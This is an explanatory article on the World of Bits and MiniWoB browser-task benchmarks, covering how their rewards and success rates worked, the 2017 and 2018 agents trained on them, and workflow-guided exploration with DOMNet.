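# World of Bits and MiniWoB: small browser tasks as a test of web agents

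## OpenAI Universe and the idea of training agents on web pages

MiniWoB, short for Mini World of Bits, is a set of small web pages for training and testing programs that operate a web browser. Each page has one short task, such as ticking the right boxes, choosing a date from a calendar or forwarding a message in a mock inbox, and code in the page checks whether the program succeeded. OpenAI released the first of these pages in December 2016. Researchers from Stanford University and OpenAI described them in a 2017 paper as part of a larger platform, World of Bits. In 2018, a Stanford group added longer and more varied tasks under the name MiniWoB++.

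Ticking boxes on a toy page has no practical use in itself, but success at it might indicate how a program would do on real websites, which are longer, messier and liable to change overnight. Researchers have since built programs that master most of the tasks, first by narrowing the range of actions a program would try, then with millions of human demonstrations, and later with language models. How much of that mastery carries over to ordinary websites is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on what one expected to carry over.

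### A remote desktop for programs

MiniWoB first appeared as part of Universe, which OpenAI launched on 5 December 2016. OpenAI's launch post, *Universe* (2016), presented the platform as a way to measure and train general intelligence on almost anything a person can do with a computer. In this literature, an *agent* is a program that repeatedly receives observations and picks actions, and its *environment* is what it acts on. Universe came with about a thousand environments, most of them Flash games (small browser games), along with Atari games and the browser tasks.

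Connecting an agent to a program had usually required access to the program's internals. With Atari games, for instance, researchers could read the score from memory. Universe instead ran the unmodified program behind a remote desktop, using VNC (Virtual Network Computing), a standard for operating one computer from another. The agent received the screen as pixels and sent back keyboard and mouse events. In principle, any program that a person can use with a screen, keyboard and mouse could become an environment.

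A remote desktop provides no measure of an agent's success, so OpenAI packaged each Universe environment with two servers. The VNC server sent pixels and received key presses and mouse events. The WebSocket server (WebSocket is a protocol for two-way messages over a network) sent the *reward*, a number that measures how well the agent is doing, and any text or diagnostic data.

In the click-button task, listed in the Farama Foundation's *Environments List*, the current catalogue of MiniWoB tasks, the page shows a generated form and the agent has to click one particular button, such as the one labelled "Submit". An *episode* is one attempt at a randomly generated page, from its appearance to the reward. The agent receives the pixels of the screen and, as Packt's *The MiniWoB benchmark* explains, a text description of the task. It responds with a list of events that move the pointer to a certain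 spot, press the mouse button and release it. Universe sends these through VNC to the browser, which reacts as it would to a person's click. Code in the page checks which button was clicked, and the reward returns through the WebSocket channel. For the agent, all this is one call to the `step()` function, which takes the action and returns the next screen, the reward, a "done" flag for the end of the episode, and some diagnostics.

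According to the documentation in OpenAI's *Universe* code repository, an agent could take no "thinking breaks", because the environment kept running whether or not the agent acted. It ran at 60 frames a second by default. Over the public internet, OpenAI measured an average delay of about 150 milliseconds, or nine frames, between something happening on the screen and the agent's response taking effect. This delay matters little for a static form, but a moving target will be in a different place by the time the agent's response takes effect.

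The agent did not receive the page's Document Object Model (*DOM*), the tree in which a browser stores the page's elements with their text and attributes. In the example, the DOM would contain an entry for each button, including one with the text "Submit". An agent with DOM access can look up that entry, while an agent that receives only pixels has to find the button on the screen and read its label. Many later agents do use the DOM, so a MiniWoB score is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs the agent received.

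### Reward, and why it may never come

*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error. The agent acts, at first more or less at random, and training makes the actions that preceded a reward more likely. This only works if the agent sometimes gets a reward by chance. In many browser tasks it rarely does, because the reward comes only at the end of the episode and only for a tiny share of the possible action sequences. Researchers call such a reward *sparse*.

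An agent that clicks at random is very unlikely to complete a task that takes several clicks. Universe transmitted a screen of 1,024 by 768 pixels, so a random click hits a button 60 pixels wide and 30 high about once in 437 tries. If the task requires two such clicks in the right order, the odds fall to about one in 190,000, and with three they are worse than one in 80 million. Restricting clicks to the part of the screen that the page occupies improves these odds a good deal, but they still shrink with each click the task requires. Typing lowers them further, because the agent must also enter the right characters. One of the harder tasks in the first MiniWoB release was replying to a contact in a simulated email client, which random clicking and typing will essentially never accomplish.

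The usual way around the problem is to show the agent how to do the task. A *demonstration* is a recording of a person doing the task, including what was on the screen and each action the person took. Universe made demonstrations easy to collect because people and agents used the same interface, so OpenAI could save the VNC traffic. *Behavioural cloning* then trains a model to predict what the person did next from what was on the screen. This is ordinary supervised learning and needs no reward. However, the model learns only about situations that people got into, so it may not act sensibly after a mistake that no demonstrator made. OpenAI therefore used cloning to give agents a sensible starting point, then switched to reinforcement learning.

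As a first result for web pages, OpenAI's launch post reported that reinforcement learning ran into difficult exploration problems on some browser tasks (the agent could not find the reward), but behavioural cloning from human data solved them. The post does not name the tasks or give success rates, so this evidence is largely anecdotal. OpenAI did give scores for Pong at four times normal speed, where its starter agent reached +17 on a scale from −21 to 21 after an hour of training, while people managed −11. This showed that an agent could learn through the laggy remote desktop. However, web forms do not provide rewards as often as Pong, where a point is scored every few seconds.

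### Why web pages as well as games

OpenAI included forms and inboxes partly for their practical use, even if games were easier to learn from. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, suggested in MIT Technology Review's *New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer* (2016) that the browser tasks could lead to an AI able to do many everyday chores. The uses OpenAI hoped for included managing email and calendars, looking things up, and completing online lessons.

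The other part was doubt about games. Andrej Karpathy, who led the browser work at OpenAI, questioned how useful they would be for building AI for the real world, according to an article excerpted by the news aggregator MacSurfer. The article added that a program learning to use a browser is, in a sense, already acting in the real world. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar argument. Vision and language research uses photographs and texts that people made for their own purposes. Simulated games are closed worlds that lack this realism, but the web has plenty of it.

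The web also has drawbacks as a training ground, which favour small artificial pages like MiniWoB's. Websites change, so an experiment on a live site is hard to repeat. An agent that learns by trial and error also makes many mistakes. Emma Brunskill, a reinforcement-learning researcher then at Carnegie Mellon University, told MIT Technology Review that everything in Universe was "a little cordoned off from society", while a failed attempt in education or health care has consequences for someone. OpenAI faced the same problem in its early work on a flight-booking task, so it used cached recordings of the sites to avoid spamming them or booking real flights. A wrong click on a MiniWoB page has no such consequences, and the next page is ready immediately.

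OpenAI released 80 tasks in December 2016, and the 2017 paper describes 100. Both figures are right, and the difference is 20 tasks that OpenDILab's *Environments List*, a copy of older documentation, lists as in the paper but missing from OpenAI's website. They include ordering food from a menu and finding a contact in a phone book. The Farama Foundation describes most of them as tasks meant for a hidden test set, which would explain why OpenAI held them back.

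### An analogue to MNIST

In its Universe launch post, OpenAI called MiniWoB an analogue to MNIST and said it believed that mastering the tasks gives "valuable signal towards models and training techniques that will perform well on full websites" and on more complex tasks.

MNIST is a collection of grey-scale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, each 28 by 28 pixels. For decades people have tried out image-recognition programs on it first. It is small and quick to run, and a method that fails on it is probably broken. Researchers can learn something from a test this easy. Convolutional neural networks, which LeCun and others developed on handwritten digits, went on to transform the recognition of ordinary photographs. But a good score on MNIST is close to a minimum requirement, because fairly simple methods already classify some 97% of the test digits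 correctly, and plenty of methods that do well there are no use on photographs.

In the same post, OpenAI compared Universe to ImageNet, whose makers had designed it to be nearly impossible, and on which error rates then fell from 28% in 2010 to 3% in 2016. MiniWoB was an easy part of Universe. Near-perfect scores on it were to be expected eventually, and OpenAI's claim is about what those scores would indicate.

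That claim has two readings, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. It may mean that a *method* transfers, so that a training technique that works on MiniWoB also works when researchers use it to train agents on real websites. Or it may mean that an *agent* transfers, so that a program trained on MiniWoB does well on an unfamiliar website without any training on it. "Training techniques" clearly refers to the method. "Models" could refer to either, since researchers use the word both for a network's design and for a particular trained network. The comparison with MNIST also favours the method. Nobody expected a network trained on digits to recognise dogs. Researchers reused the convolutional design for photographs, but they had to train those networks on photographs.

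OpenAI's ambitions for Universe went further than this. In Quartz's *A new tool lets artificially intelligent algorithms control computers*, Sutskever described wanting to "take the agent and place it in a new world" and have it work out what to do. This would require the trained agent itself to transfer, which was a long way off in 2016. José Hernández-Orallo, who studies how to measure machine intelligence, gave an example in Scientific American's *Tech Giants Open Virtual Worlds to Bevy of AI Programs*. Neural networks could learn quite quickly to find their way through a 3D maze, but if one changed the colour of the maze, the system was "completely lost". One could use the same method to train a new network on the new maze, but the existing agent was useless there.

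There is also a middle case, in which an agent trained on one set of tasks gets some further training on another. OpenAI tested this in its 2018 *Retro Contest*, which used levels from the Sonic the Hedgehog video games. One standard reinforcement-learning algorithm played each new level for up to about 18 hours, and it scored nearly twice as high when it had first practiced on a set of training levels as when it started from nothing. People with two hours of practice and one hour on each new level still did far better. The agent needed training on the new levels too, so an experiment of this kind gives some idea of how much earlier training helps but does not show that an agent could manage with earlier training alone.

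### The end of Universe and what became of the tasks

OpenAI soon deprecated Universe in favour of Gym Retro, a new library of console games, in a notice at the top of Universe's code repository. The notice links to the contest announcement of 5 April 2018, and OpenAI archived the companion repository, *universe-starter-agent*, on 7 April.

In that announcement, OpenAI wrote that it had not been able to get good results from Universe because the environments ran asynchronously, could run only in real time, and were often unreliable when the software had to detect the state of a game from the screen. "Asynchronously" means that the environment does not wait for the agent, so the same action can have a different effect depending on the lag. Running only in real time made training slow. OpenAI spoke of agents that needed tens of millions of trials, and ten million episodes of ten seconds each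 take more than three years on one copy of an environment, or about two months on the 20 parallel copies for which OpenAI had designed the software. A simulator that runs faster than real time shortens this by as much as the hardware allows. Many Flash games also kept their score where no outside program could easily read it, so OpenAI had trained a neural network to read the digits from the screen, and any misreading gave the agent a false reward.

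That last fault is unlikely to have been a problem for MiniWoB, where code in the page determines the reward. The other two applied to everything in Universe. OpenAI did not mention the browser tasks in the announcement, so there is no documented verdict on them, and the end of Universe is not enough to conclude that training on web pages had failed. Gym Retro did not replace them. The full version, which OpenAI released in May 2018, contained over 1,000 games and was a platform for research on games only. OpenAI also archived the *Gym Retro* repository, on 29 May 2026.

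The browser tasks outlived both, and most researchers now run them through the Farama Foundation's *MiniWoB++*, a library of over 100 web environments that builds on the Stanford extension. An unofficial port exists for BrowserGym, a software framework for web agents. Instead of a remote desktop, the Farama library uses Selenium, a tool that lets a program control a browser directly. Timing still causes some trouble. The Farama Foundation offers versions of six tasks without their animations and delays, and sets aside five others, such as keeping the mouse inside a moving circle, because the agent has to wait for something to happen before it can act.

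## The 2017 task sets and the first agents trained on them

When OpenAI launched its browser tasks, it made a claim about what mastering them would indicate but provided hardly any measurements. Shi and colleagues supplied some in August 2017, when they presented World of Bits at the International Conference on Machine Learning. World of Bits also added two task sets to the small hand-made pages of MiniWoB: FormWoB, which uses recordings of airline websites, and QAWoB, a collection of questions that crowdworkers wrote about websites they picked themselves.

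Each set is a different compromise between realism and control. Live websites are varied, but researchers also need a reward that a computer can calculate and a page that will behave the same way next year. Shi and colleagues named these as their main challenges, and later designers faced them too. One of the creators of WebShop, a simulated online shop from 2022, called the work of Shi and colleagues one of its core inspirations.

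All the tasks use the same interface. According to Shi and colleagues, the agent receives the pixels of the screen, the text of the DOM and the reward. Agents in Universe did not receive the DOM. The agent can press keys and move the pointer to any pixel, with or without the mouse button held down. It has no single action for setting a date to 14 March, so it has to click on the date field, page through the calendar until March appears, and click on the right day.

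### MiniWoB: pages written for the purpose

MiniWoB has 100 web pages, each 160 pixels wide and 210 high, about the size of an Atari game's screen. The researchers wrote the pages in HTML, CSS and JavaScript, with a separate reward function for each.

The Farama Foundation's *Creating a Custom Environment*, a tutorial for the current version of the library, shows how little such a page needs. At the start of an episode, the page picks a random number from 2 to 5 and puts it in the instruction at the top, such as "Click Hello 4 times, then click Submit". The page also displays a "Hello" button, a "Submit" button and a counter. When the agent clicks "Submit", the code compares the counter with the number in the instruction. If they match, the episode ends with a reward of 1, scaled down by the time the agent has used. If they don't, the reward is −1 regardless of time.

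Shi and colleagues reduced the reward for a correct answer as time passed, to encourage agents to be quick. With a ten-second timer, a correct answer earns 0.8 after two seconds and 0.1 after nine. Some tasks also give partial rewards for partly correct answers, according to the Farama Foundation's *Reward*.

The page's code both generates the question and contains the answer, so the reward is exact and nobody has to label anything. The page can generate new episodes indefinitely without a network connection. Anyone with a copy of the file has the same task, which makes experiments highly reproducible.

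A limitation of MiniWoB is that everything on the page is there for the task. In *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) report that a MiniWoB page has roughly 10 to 50 DOM elements, compared with more than 200 on one airline's booking form. An agent therefore has much less to ignore. The instructions also come from templates, so an agent may do well without handling the many ways people phrase a request.

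Some of the tasks also have little to do with the web. The Farama Foundation's catalogue includes bisecting an angle, solving an equation for X and winning a game of tic-tac-toe. An agent could be good at filling in forms and still fail all of these, so an average over the 100 tasks mixes such failures with failures to operate a page. The set also can't grow quickly, because a programmer has to write a page and a reward function for each new task.

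### FormWoB: recorded airline sites

For FormWoB, Shi and colleagues recorded the requests a browser sent to four existing flight-booking websites and the responses it received. When the agent clicks on something that sends a request, a replay system looks for the same request in the recording and returns the stored response, so the page behaves as if it were live. If the recording doesn't contain the request, the episode ends with a reward of zero.

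The agent is given a list of fields and values, such as "Departure City: New York", and has to enter the values in the airline's search form. Liu and colleagues, who later rebuilt one of these tasks, describe the reward as the fraction of fields that are correct in the submitted form, provided all the required fields are filled in.

These forms make the tasks considerably more realistic, since airlines designed them for customers rather than for training agents. They contain awkward components such as date pickers and text boxes that suggest airports as the user types. Liu and colleagues report that a typical episode on the Alaska Airlines form takes at least 11 actions.

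But the site can be reproduced only along the routes that somebody recorded. Suppose a form suggests airports by sending a request after each letter typed in the "From" box, and the recording covers "Bos" but not the typo "Bod". On the live site, a person would delete the last letter and continue. In the replay, the typo may end the episode with a reward of zero. An agent can also get zero for doing something sensible that no demonstrator did, such as looking at a different month first. FormWoB has realistic pages but allows fewer mistakes and detours than the real sites, which probably makes it harder for an agent to learn how to recover from mistakes.

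A booking form also depends on the current date. In their version of the Alaska Airlines task, Liu and colleagues fixed the date at 1 March 2017 and replaced the airline's server with a JavaScript function. These changes made the task somewhat less realistic but let the page work like the rest of MiniWoB. The later ports of the Alaska Airlines and American Airlines forms listed by the Farama Foundation also give a reward of −1 when a required field is empty or the agent leaves the page. Giving −1 rather than zero can affect the success rate as Shi and colleagues defined it.

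### QAWoB: questions from crowdworkers

Four websites is a small set, and converting each one takes work. Crowdworkers did most of the work for QAWoB, which has 521 question templates. In the procedure Shi and colleagues designed, one worker proposes a website and writes a question with one or more blanks, such as "What is the cheapest hotel in ___?" (a made-up example). A different worker fills in the blanks and looks for the answer on the site, using an interface that records the actions and the DOM element the worker marks as the answer. The agent earns its reward by clicking on that element. As with the airline sites, the researchers stored the web traffic to have an offline copy.

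This makes the reward easy to program, because the code only has to check whether the agent clicked on the marked element and doesn't have to interpret hotel prices. Each task comes with a demonstration, and people with no stake in the research came up with the questions. If the aim is to cover a large part of the web, this is the most promising of the designs.

It also limits tasks to those whose answer is visible somewhere on the site as a single element, which rules out sending a message, changing a setting or adding up two prices. The marked element is not always the only correct one. If the hotel's price appears both in a list and next to a photograph, and the worker marked the one in the list, an agent that clicks on the other gets no reward even though its answer is right. The worker may also have marked a wrong answer. Such errors have to be found one by one, whereas a programmer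 who finds a bug in a coded MiniWoB reward can fix it for all episodes at once.

The offline copy has the same limits as FormWoB's, on a larger scale. A website usually has several ways to find something (the search box, the menus, a link on the front page), and a recording of one person's search won't cover them all.

### How Shi and colleagues counted success

For MiniWoB, Shi and colleagues reported a success rate instead of the average reward. They divided the number of episodes with a positive reward by the number with a non-zero reward, then divided the result by the human rate on the same task. A score of 100% therefore means the agent matched the human rate, and they counted a task as solved if the agent scored at least 50%.

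Under this rule, a correct answer after nine seconds counts the same as one after two seconds, although their rewards are 0.1 and 0.8. Partly correct answers also count as successes in tasks that give partial rewards. An agent that enters one correct field out of four on a flight form gets a positive reward of 0.25. For this reason, Liu and colleagues reported the average reward for their flight task, saying that the success rate there was artificially high.

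Leaving out episodes with zero reward could matter even more. In an invented example, an agent plays 100 episodes, of which 24 end with a positive reward, 24 with a negative one and 52 with zero. Its success rate is 24%, but leaving out the zeros raises it to 24 out of 48, or 50%. If people succeed 96% of the time and never get a zero, the normalised score rises from 25% to 52%, and the task counts as solved even though the agent failed in 76 of the 100 episodes.

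Leaving out zero rewards probably did not inflate the 2017 MiniWoB scores by much. According to the Farama Foundation, the reward in the current library is 0 at every step until the episode ends, when it takes a value between −1 and 1. If Shi and colleagues counted rewards step by step, leaving out the zeros would remove only the steps before the outcome was decided, and every finished episode would still count. Liu and colleagues removed partial rewards, measured the share of all test episodes with a reward of +1, and called this equivalent to the 2017 definition. Tianlin Shi and Percy Liang co-wrote both papers, so they were in a good position to know. On the flight sites, however, a failed episode can end with a reward of zero, so applying the formula there would leave out failures.

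Dividing by the human rate is easier to defend, since some MiniWoB tasks are hard for people within the time limit. But it also lowers the success rate an agent needs on those tasks. If people complete a task 60% of the time, an agent that completes it 30% of the time counts as having "solved" it, even though it fails 70% of the time.

### The agent and its training

The researchers collected about ten minutes of human demonstrations for each of the 100 MiniWoB tasks, or about 17 hours in total. Liu and colleagues put this at about 200 demonstrations per task on average, which works out at about three seconds each.

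The agent was a convolutional neural network, which passes small filters over an image to detect simple features like edges, then combines these into larger shapes in further layers. With only the image as input, the network would have had to learn to read from a few hours of clicking. Shi and colleagues therefore gave it a second input, a map of the page that marks where the text in the DOM matches words in the instruction. If the instruction is to click on "Submit", the map marks the "Submit" button, and the network can learn to click on the marked area.

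So the 2017 agent used the page's code, although Liu and colleagues describe it as relying primarily on pixels. This matters when comparing it with agents that see only the screen. The map also depends on matching words in the instruction with words on the page. It helps the agent find a button whose label appears in the instruction, but not the sum of two numbers or the largest number on a set of cards, because the instruction doesn't contain those answers.

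The network could take any of 1,200 mouse actions on a grid laid over the page, and it could also press keys. The page has 33,600 pixels, so the grid removed many nearly identical options. The researchers trained the network by behavioural cloning and then by reinforcement learning, the order OpenAI had already used in Universe.

The cloned agent averaged 24.8% of the human success rate across the tasks, and reinforcement learning raised this to 34.8%. An agent that chose actions at random averaged 20.8%.

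So 17 hours of demonstrations bought an improvement of four percentage points over random actions. Reinforcement learning added ten. If one rescales the averages so that random actions score 0 and people score 100, the cloned agent gets about 5 and the final agent about 18. (This is only a rough guide, since one should really rescale task by task.)

These numbers are less encouraging than OpenAI's launch post, which reported that behavioural cloning solved browser tasks on which reinforcement learning got stuck. The two may be compatible, because the post concerned a few unnamed tasks and an average can be low even if cloning solved a few of them. But the post was too optimistic as a general description of cloning on MiniWoB. Liu and colleagues summed up the 2017 findings by saying that reinforcement learning that started from a cloned agent often did no better than reinforcement learning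 alone.

### Why random actions did so well

The random agent scored 20.8% by taking 12 actions a second on a MiniWoB page, which is much smaller than a full remote desktop. The earlier estimate that a random click hits a given button about once in 437 tries was for one click on a full desktop, so it doesn't conflict with this score.

The number of tries depends on the timer. In an example in the Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage*, a correct click after a two-second wait earns a reward of about 0.8, which implies a ten-second timer, long enough for 120 random actions.

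Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of the 1,200 mouse actions hit the right button and that no other action ends the episode. The chance that at least one of 120 random actions succeeds is

1 − (1 − 5/1200)^120 ≈ 0.39

so an agent with no idea what it is doing completes the task 39% of the time. If there is also a wrong button of the same size, and clicking on it ends the episode, the figure falls to about 32%. If the task requires clicks on two such buttons in the right order, and stray clicks do no harm, it is 9%. With three buttons, it is 1.4%.

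Scoring by success rate also helps the random agent, whose successful clicks often come late in the episode. The time-weighted reward for a late success is small, but the success rate counts it in full. Average rewards would have shown a wider gap between the random agent and a person who finishes in three seconds.

Typing tasks are much harder to solve by luck. Suppose the agent has already clicked on the right text box and presses only letter keys. Five key presses then have about a one in 12 million chance of spelling a given five-letter name. The name could begin at 116 places in a sequence of 120 key presses, so the chance that it appears anywhere is around one in 100,000, and even then the box would also contain other letters. The random agent's 20.8% must therefore come almost entirely from tasks that require only the mouse.

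The trained agent was uneven in a similar way, and could hardly do the tasks that look most like useful work on a website. After cloning and reinforcement learning, it reached 7.8% of the human rate on tasks that need both mouse and keyboard, and 4.3% on compound tasks, which combine several interactions. Its average of 34.8% therefore depends heavily on the remaining, simpler tasks, where it was more likely to find reward by accident.

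MiniWoB was harder for the standard methods of 2017 than OpenAI's comparison with MNIST might suggest. Fairly simple methods get most MNIST digits right, but the standard methods of 2017 scored far lower on MiniWoB, so a good score would have been a notable result at the time.

### Booking flights

On the flight-booking sites, Shi and colleagues reported that the agent reached 20–30% of human-level performance on the queries it had trained on and 16% on test queries it had not seen. A query is a particular combination of values, such as cities and dates. The drop suggests that the agent had partly learned the individual queries instead of how to fill in the form for any query.

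The test queries were for the same kind of form on the same sites as the training queries, so the 16% doesn't measure how the agent would do on an unfamiliar website. It also doesn't show whether an agent trained on MiniWoB could book flights, because the researchers trained this agent on flight queries. The results are evidence about whether the method transfers, which is the more modest reading of OpenAI's claim. The same basic method produced some learning on copies of real websites, but not much.

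For the Alaska Airlines site, Liu and colleagues report that the best 2017 result was an average reward of 0.57, using around 80 demonstrations. This is well above 20–30%, perhaps because it is the best result on a single site. The reward gave partial credit for a query made up of two airports and two dates, so 0.57 is equivalent to slightly more than two correct fields out of four. A customer who searched with two wrong fields would see the wrong flights.

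Still, these scores are better evidence of learning than similar scores on MiniWoB, where random clicking explains a good part of the average. Liu and colleagues estimated that a random agent has a chance below 10⁻²⁰ of getting any positive reward on their version of the Alaska Airlines form, even with partial credit, because it must fill in all the required fields before it earns anything. Random clicking therefore explains essentially none of the agent's reward on this form.

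The agent's main failure was that it could not recover once it left the situations in the demonstrations. If, for illustration, it chose the right action 95% of the time on a form that required 11 actions, it would get through only 57% of episodes without a mistake. At 90%, it would do so in 31%. A person also makes mistakes, but notices when the wrong month is showing and goes back. The cloned agent has few examples of such corrections to copy, so one mistake tends to lead to another.

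Reinforcement learning should help with this, because the agent practises on the situations that its own mistakes produce. But it learns to recover from them only if it sometimes goes on to earn a reward. That is rare on a long form, and on a replayed site the mistake may already have ended the episode. More demonstrations of flawless bookings would not help much either, but demonstrations of people correcting mistakes might.

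The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* quotes the 2017 paper as concluding that standard techniques gave "adequate results" but that the gap between agents and humans remained large. The 4.3% result on compound tasks is too low to call adequate. Casey Chu, who worked on OpenAI's later ChatGPT agent, traced that project back to around 2017 and said that the part that operates a computer was codenamed "World of Bits 2".

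Karpathy, one of the paper's authors, later called the work "way too early" in an interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, and said that OpenAI should not have been working on it at the time. In his view, an agent that presses keys and clicks at random finds too few rewards to learn from, and the early agents lacked the knowledge that neural networks now acquire from pre-training on large amounts of text. Today's computer-using agents start from a language model for this reason.

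The results for typing and compound tasks fit this account well, but it was made in hindsight, and parts of it are too strong. Reinforcement learning did improve the 2017 agent by ten points. A year later, Liu and colleagues obtained an average reward of 0.97 on a copy of the same Alaska Airlines task, using a single demonstration and no large language model, so for that form at least, a better way of using demonstrations was enough.

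## Workflow-guided exploration and MiniWoB++

Demonstrations worked better when they were used to limit what the agent tries, a method Liu and colleagues called *workflow-guided exploration*. A program uses the recordings to identify which kinds of action are worth trying at each step, and the agent practises within those limits instead of copying the people in the recordings.

The usual remedy for sparse rewards was to train the agent to imitate some demonstrations first, but Liu and colleagues saw a risk of *overfitting*. Ten demonstrations cover very few of the pages an agent will meet. A large neural network can reproduce all ten perfectly and still learn a wrong rule, such as clicking on the third email because that happened to be right in most of the recordings. A smaller network would memorise less, but they argued that it would also be too inflexible to interpret a web page.

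Workflow-guided exploration uses two policies, which are rules for picking an agent's actions. A very simple policy explores, and a large neural network learns from the successful episodes.

### From a demonstration to a lattice of workflows

If the instruction is to forward Bob's email to Alice, the agent receives it as a list of fields, with "forward" as the task, "Bob" as the sender and "Alice" as the recipient. In the demonstration, a person clicks on Bob's email, clicks on "Forward", types "Alice" into the address box and clicks on "Send".

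These exact actions won't work in the next episode, where the email may come from Ilka and appear lower in the inbox. The same general steps still work: click an email title, click a "Forward" button, type an address into a text box, and click a "Send" button. A sequence like this is a *workflow*. Each step is a constraint that takes the current page and returns the set of actions allowed on it.

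To find the constraints, a program lists every one that the person's action satisfies. The click on Bob's email might satisfy all of these:

- click on any element with the tag "div";
- click on an element near the text "Bob";
- click on an element whose text is the sender named in the instruction.

The first constraint is too general, since a page can have dozens of such elements. The second is too specific and fails when the email comes from someone else. The third works for any sender. A single recording isn't enough to determine which constraint is best, so the program keeps them all.

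Liu and colleagues wrote a small language for these constraints. It can select elements by their tag, text or class (a label that web designers use for styling), or by whether they are within 30 pixels of another element or in the same row or column as it. A constraint can combine at most three such conditions, because the number of possible constraints would otherwise grow too large.

A workflow can combine any constraint for the first step with any constraint for the second, and so on. If each of the four actions in the email demonstration satisfied ten constraints, there would be 10,000 possible workflows. The program stores them as a *lattice*, a diagram in which every path from start to finish is one workflow. The lattice for this example would hold only 40 constraints, ten for each step. It also has shortcuts that skip a step, in case the person clicked something by accident, or merge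 two rounds of typing in the same box.

### Learning which steps to try

The simple policy, which Liu and colleagues call the workflow policy, makes three kinds of random choice. At the start of an episode, it picks a demonstration *d* whose goal resembles the current goal *g*:

p(d | g) ∝ exp[sim(g, g_d)]

Here g_d is the goal of the demonstration. The similarity is 1 if both goals have the same fields and −∞ if they don't. Since exp(−∞) is zero, the policy picks uniformly at random among the demonstrations whose goals have the same fields as the current one.

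At each time step *t*, it then picks a constraint *z* from those in the lattice:

π_w(z | d, t) = exp(ψ_{z,t,d}) / Σ_{z′} exp(ψ_{z′,t,d})

Each ψ is a single number that the policy learns, and a constraint with a higher ψ is more likely to be picked. Finally, the policy picks an action at random from the set z_t(s_t) that the constraint allows on the current page s_t:

p(a_t | z_t, s_t) = 1 / |z_t(s_t)|

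The bars stand for the number of actions in the set. If a constraint allows four clicks, each has a one in four chance of being chosen.

In an invented example, the agent has opened the email and should now click "Forward". The lattice has three constraints for this step. One allows only the "Forward" button, another allows ten elements including the button, and the third allows several elements near the text "Bob" but not the button. If the policy picks each constraint a third of the time, its chance of clicking the button is (1 + 1/10 + 0)/3, or about 37%. Once it learns to pick the first constraint 90% of the time and each of the others 5%, the chance rises to about 90%.

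The probability of a whole episode *e* is the product of these chances over all its steps, together with the probability of picking the demonstration and of the page reacting as it did:

p(e | g) = p(d | g) ∏_t p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) Σ_z p(a_t | z, s_t) π_w(z | d, t)

After each episode, the policy compares the reward with a baseline for that demonstration and step. For the constraints that could have led to the actions it took, it raises ψ if the reward is above the baseline and lowers it if the reward is below. This update is a variant of REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

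The formula for picking a constraint does not include the page s_t, so Liu and colleagues call the policy *environment-blind*. It can choose "click on a text box" whether or not the page has one. The page is used only afterwards, to turn the constraint into a set of elements. Because the policy ignores the page, it has very few parameters to learn, so it learns quickly and cannot memorise pages.

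### How much the constraints help

Suppose a task takes four steps, the page offers 40 possible actions at each, and only one sequence earns the reward. There are 40⁴ = 2,560,000 sequences, so an agent that acts at random for 1,000 episodes has about a 0.04% chance of ever seeing the reward. If the constraints leave four actions at each step, including the right one, there are 4⁴ = 256 sequences. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 episodes is then 98%. (The numbers are for illustration. The actual savings depend on the page, and on how soon the policy settles on good constraints.)

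The advantage grows with the length of the task. Reducing the options at each step tenfold makes the search 10,000 times smaller over four steps and a trillion times smaller over twelve. But four options at each of twelve steps still leave almost 17 million sequences, so a long task needs much tighter constraints than a short one.

### DOMNet, the network that learns the task

The workflow policy can find rewards but usually can't do a task reliably. In one workflow it learned for the search-engine task, the agent types a query, clicks "Search", clicks ">" once and then clicks the wanted result. This workflow fails when the result is on the first or third page instead of the second.

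The agent stores every episode that earns a reward of +1 in a *replay buffer*, and a separate neural network, DOMNet, trains on these episodes. Because the buffer contains only successes, this part of the training is much like cloning, except that DOMNet learns from the agent's own successes on many different random pages instead of from ten human recordings. DOMNet also practises without the constraints, and its successes go into the buffer too.

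DOMNet represents each element in the page's DOM by its tag, class and text. It adds information about the elements within 30 pixels and those close by in the tree, because a checkbox often has no text of its own and makes sense only with the label beside it. It also marks which of the element's words appear in the goal. The network then weights the elements by their relevance to the goal and outputs a probability for each possible click or typing action.

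The 2017 agent of Shi and colleagues worked mainly from pixels, so comparing the two systems mixes the effect of a better network with that of better exploration. To separate these effects, Liu and colleagues also trained DOMNet the old way, with cloning followed by reinforcement learning. This alone beat the 2017 results on most tasks, even though it used 10 demonstrations per task and the 2017 agent used about 200. Workflow-guided exploration then improved results on the harder tasks further. The complete system beat the 2017 agent on all but two of the original tasks they tested, though part of that improvement came from the network.

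### What MiniWoB++ added

Many of the original tasks were too short and regular to show what exploration could do, so Liu and colleagues wrote harder ones and released them as MiniWoB++. Some are longer versions of existing tasks. Others replace words on the page with synonyms, rearrange the form in each episode, or give the instruction in everyday language. The Farama Foundation's catalogue lists 12 additional tasks, including a login form that a popup may interrupt.

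To collect everyday language, Liu and colleagues asked people to rephrase instructions. "Forward Bob's message to Alice" might become "Email Alice the email I got from Bob". They then replaced the names with blanks to make templates for new instructions. According to the Farama Foundation's catalogue, one version of the email task has 100 templates for each kind of request.

Later papers often use the name MiniWoB++ for the old and new tasks together, so an agent with a high score on MiniWoB++ may never have attempted the harder tasks.

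The table gives the success rates, in percent, that Liu and colleagues reported for eight of the new tasks and three related old ones. "Steps" is the largest number of actions a perfect agent would need. Both ways of training DOMNet used 10 demonstrations.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Steps | DOMNet, cloning + reinforcement learning | Workflow policy alone | DOMNet, workflow-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
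| click-checkboxes | Tick up to 6 named boxes | 7 | 98 | 81 | 100 |
| click-checkboxes-large (new) | Tick 5 to 12 named boxes | 13 | 0 | 43 | 84 |
| click-checkboxes-soft (new) | Tick boxes described by synonyms | 7 | 51 | 34 | 94 |
| click-checkboxes-transfer (new) | Train with up to 3 boxes, then face a different number | 7 | 64 | 17 | 64 |
| multi-ordering (new) | Fill in a form whose fields change order | 4 | 5 | 78 | 100 |
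| multi-layout (new) | Fill in a form whose layout changes | 4 | 99 | 9 | 100 |
| social-media | Act on one specified post | 2 | 15 | 2 | 100 |
| social-media-some (new) | Act on a given number of matching posts | 12 | 2 | 3 | 42 |
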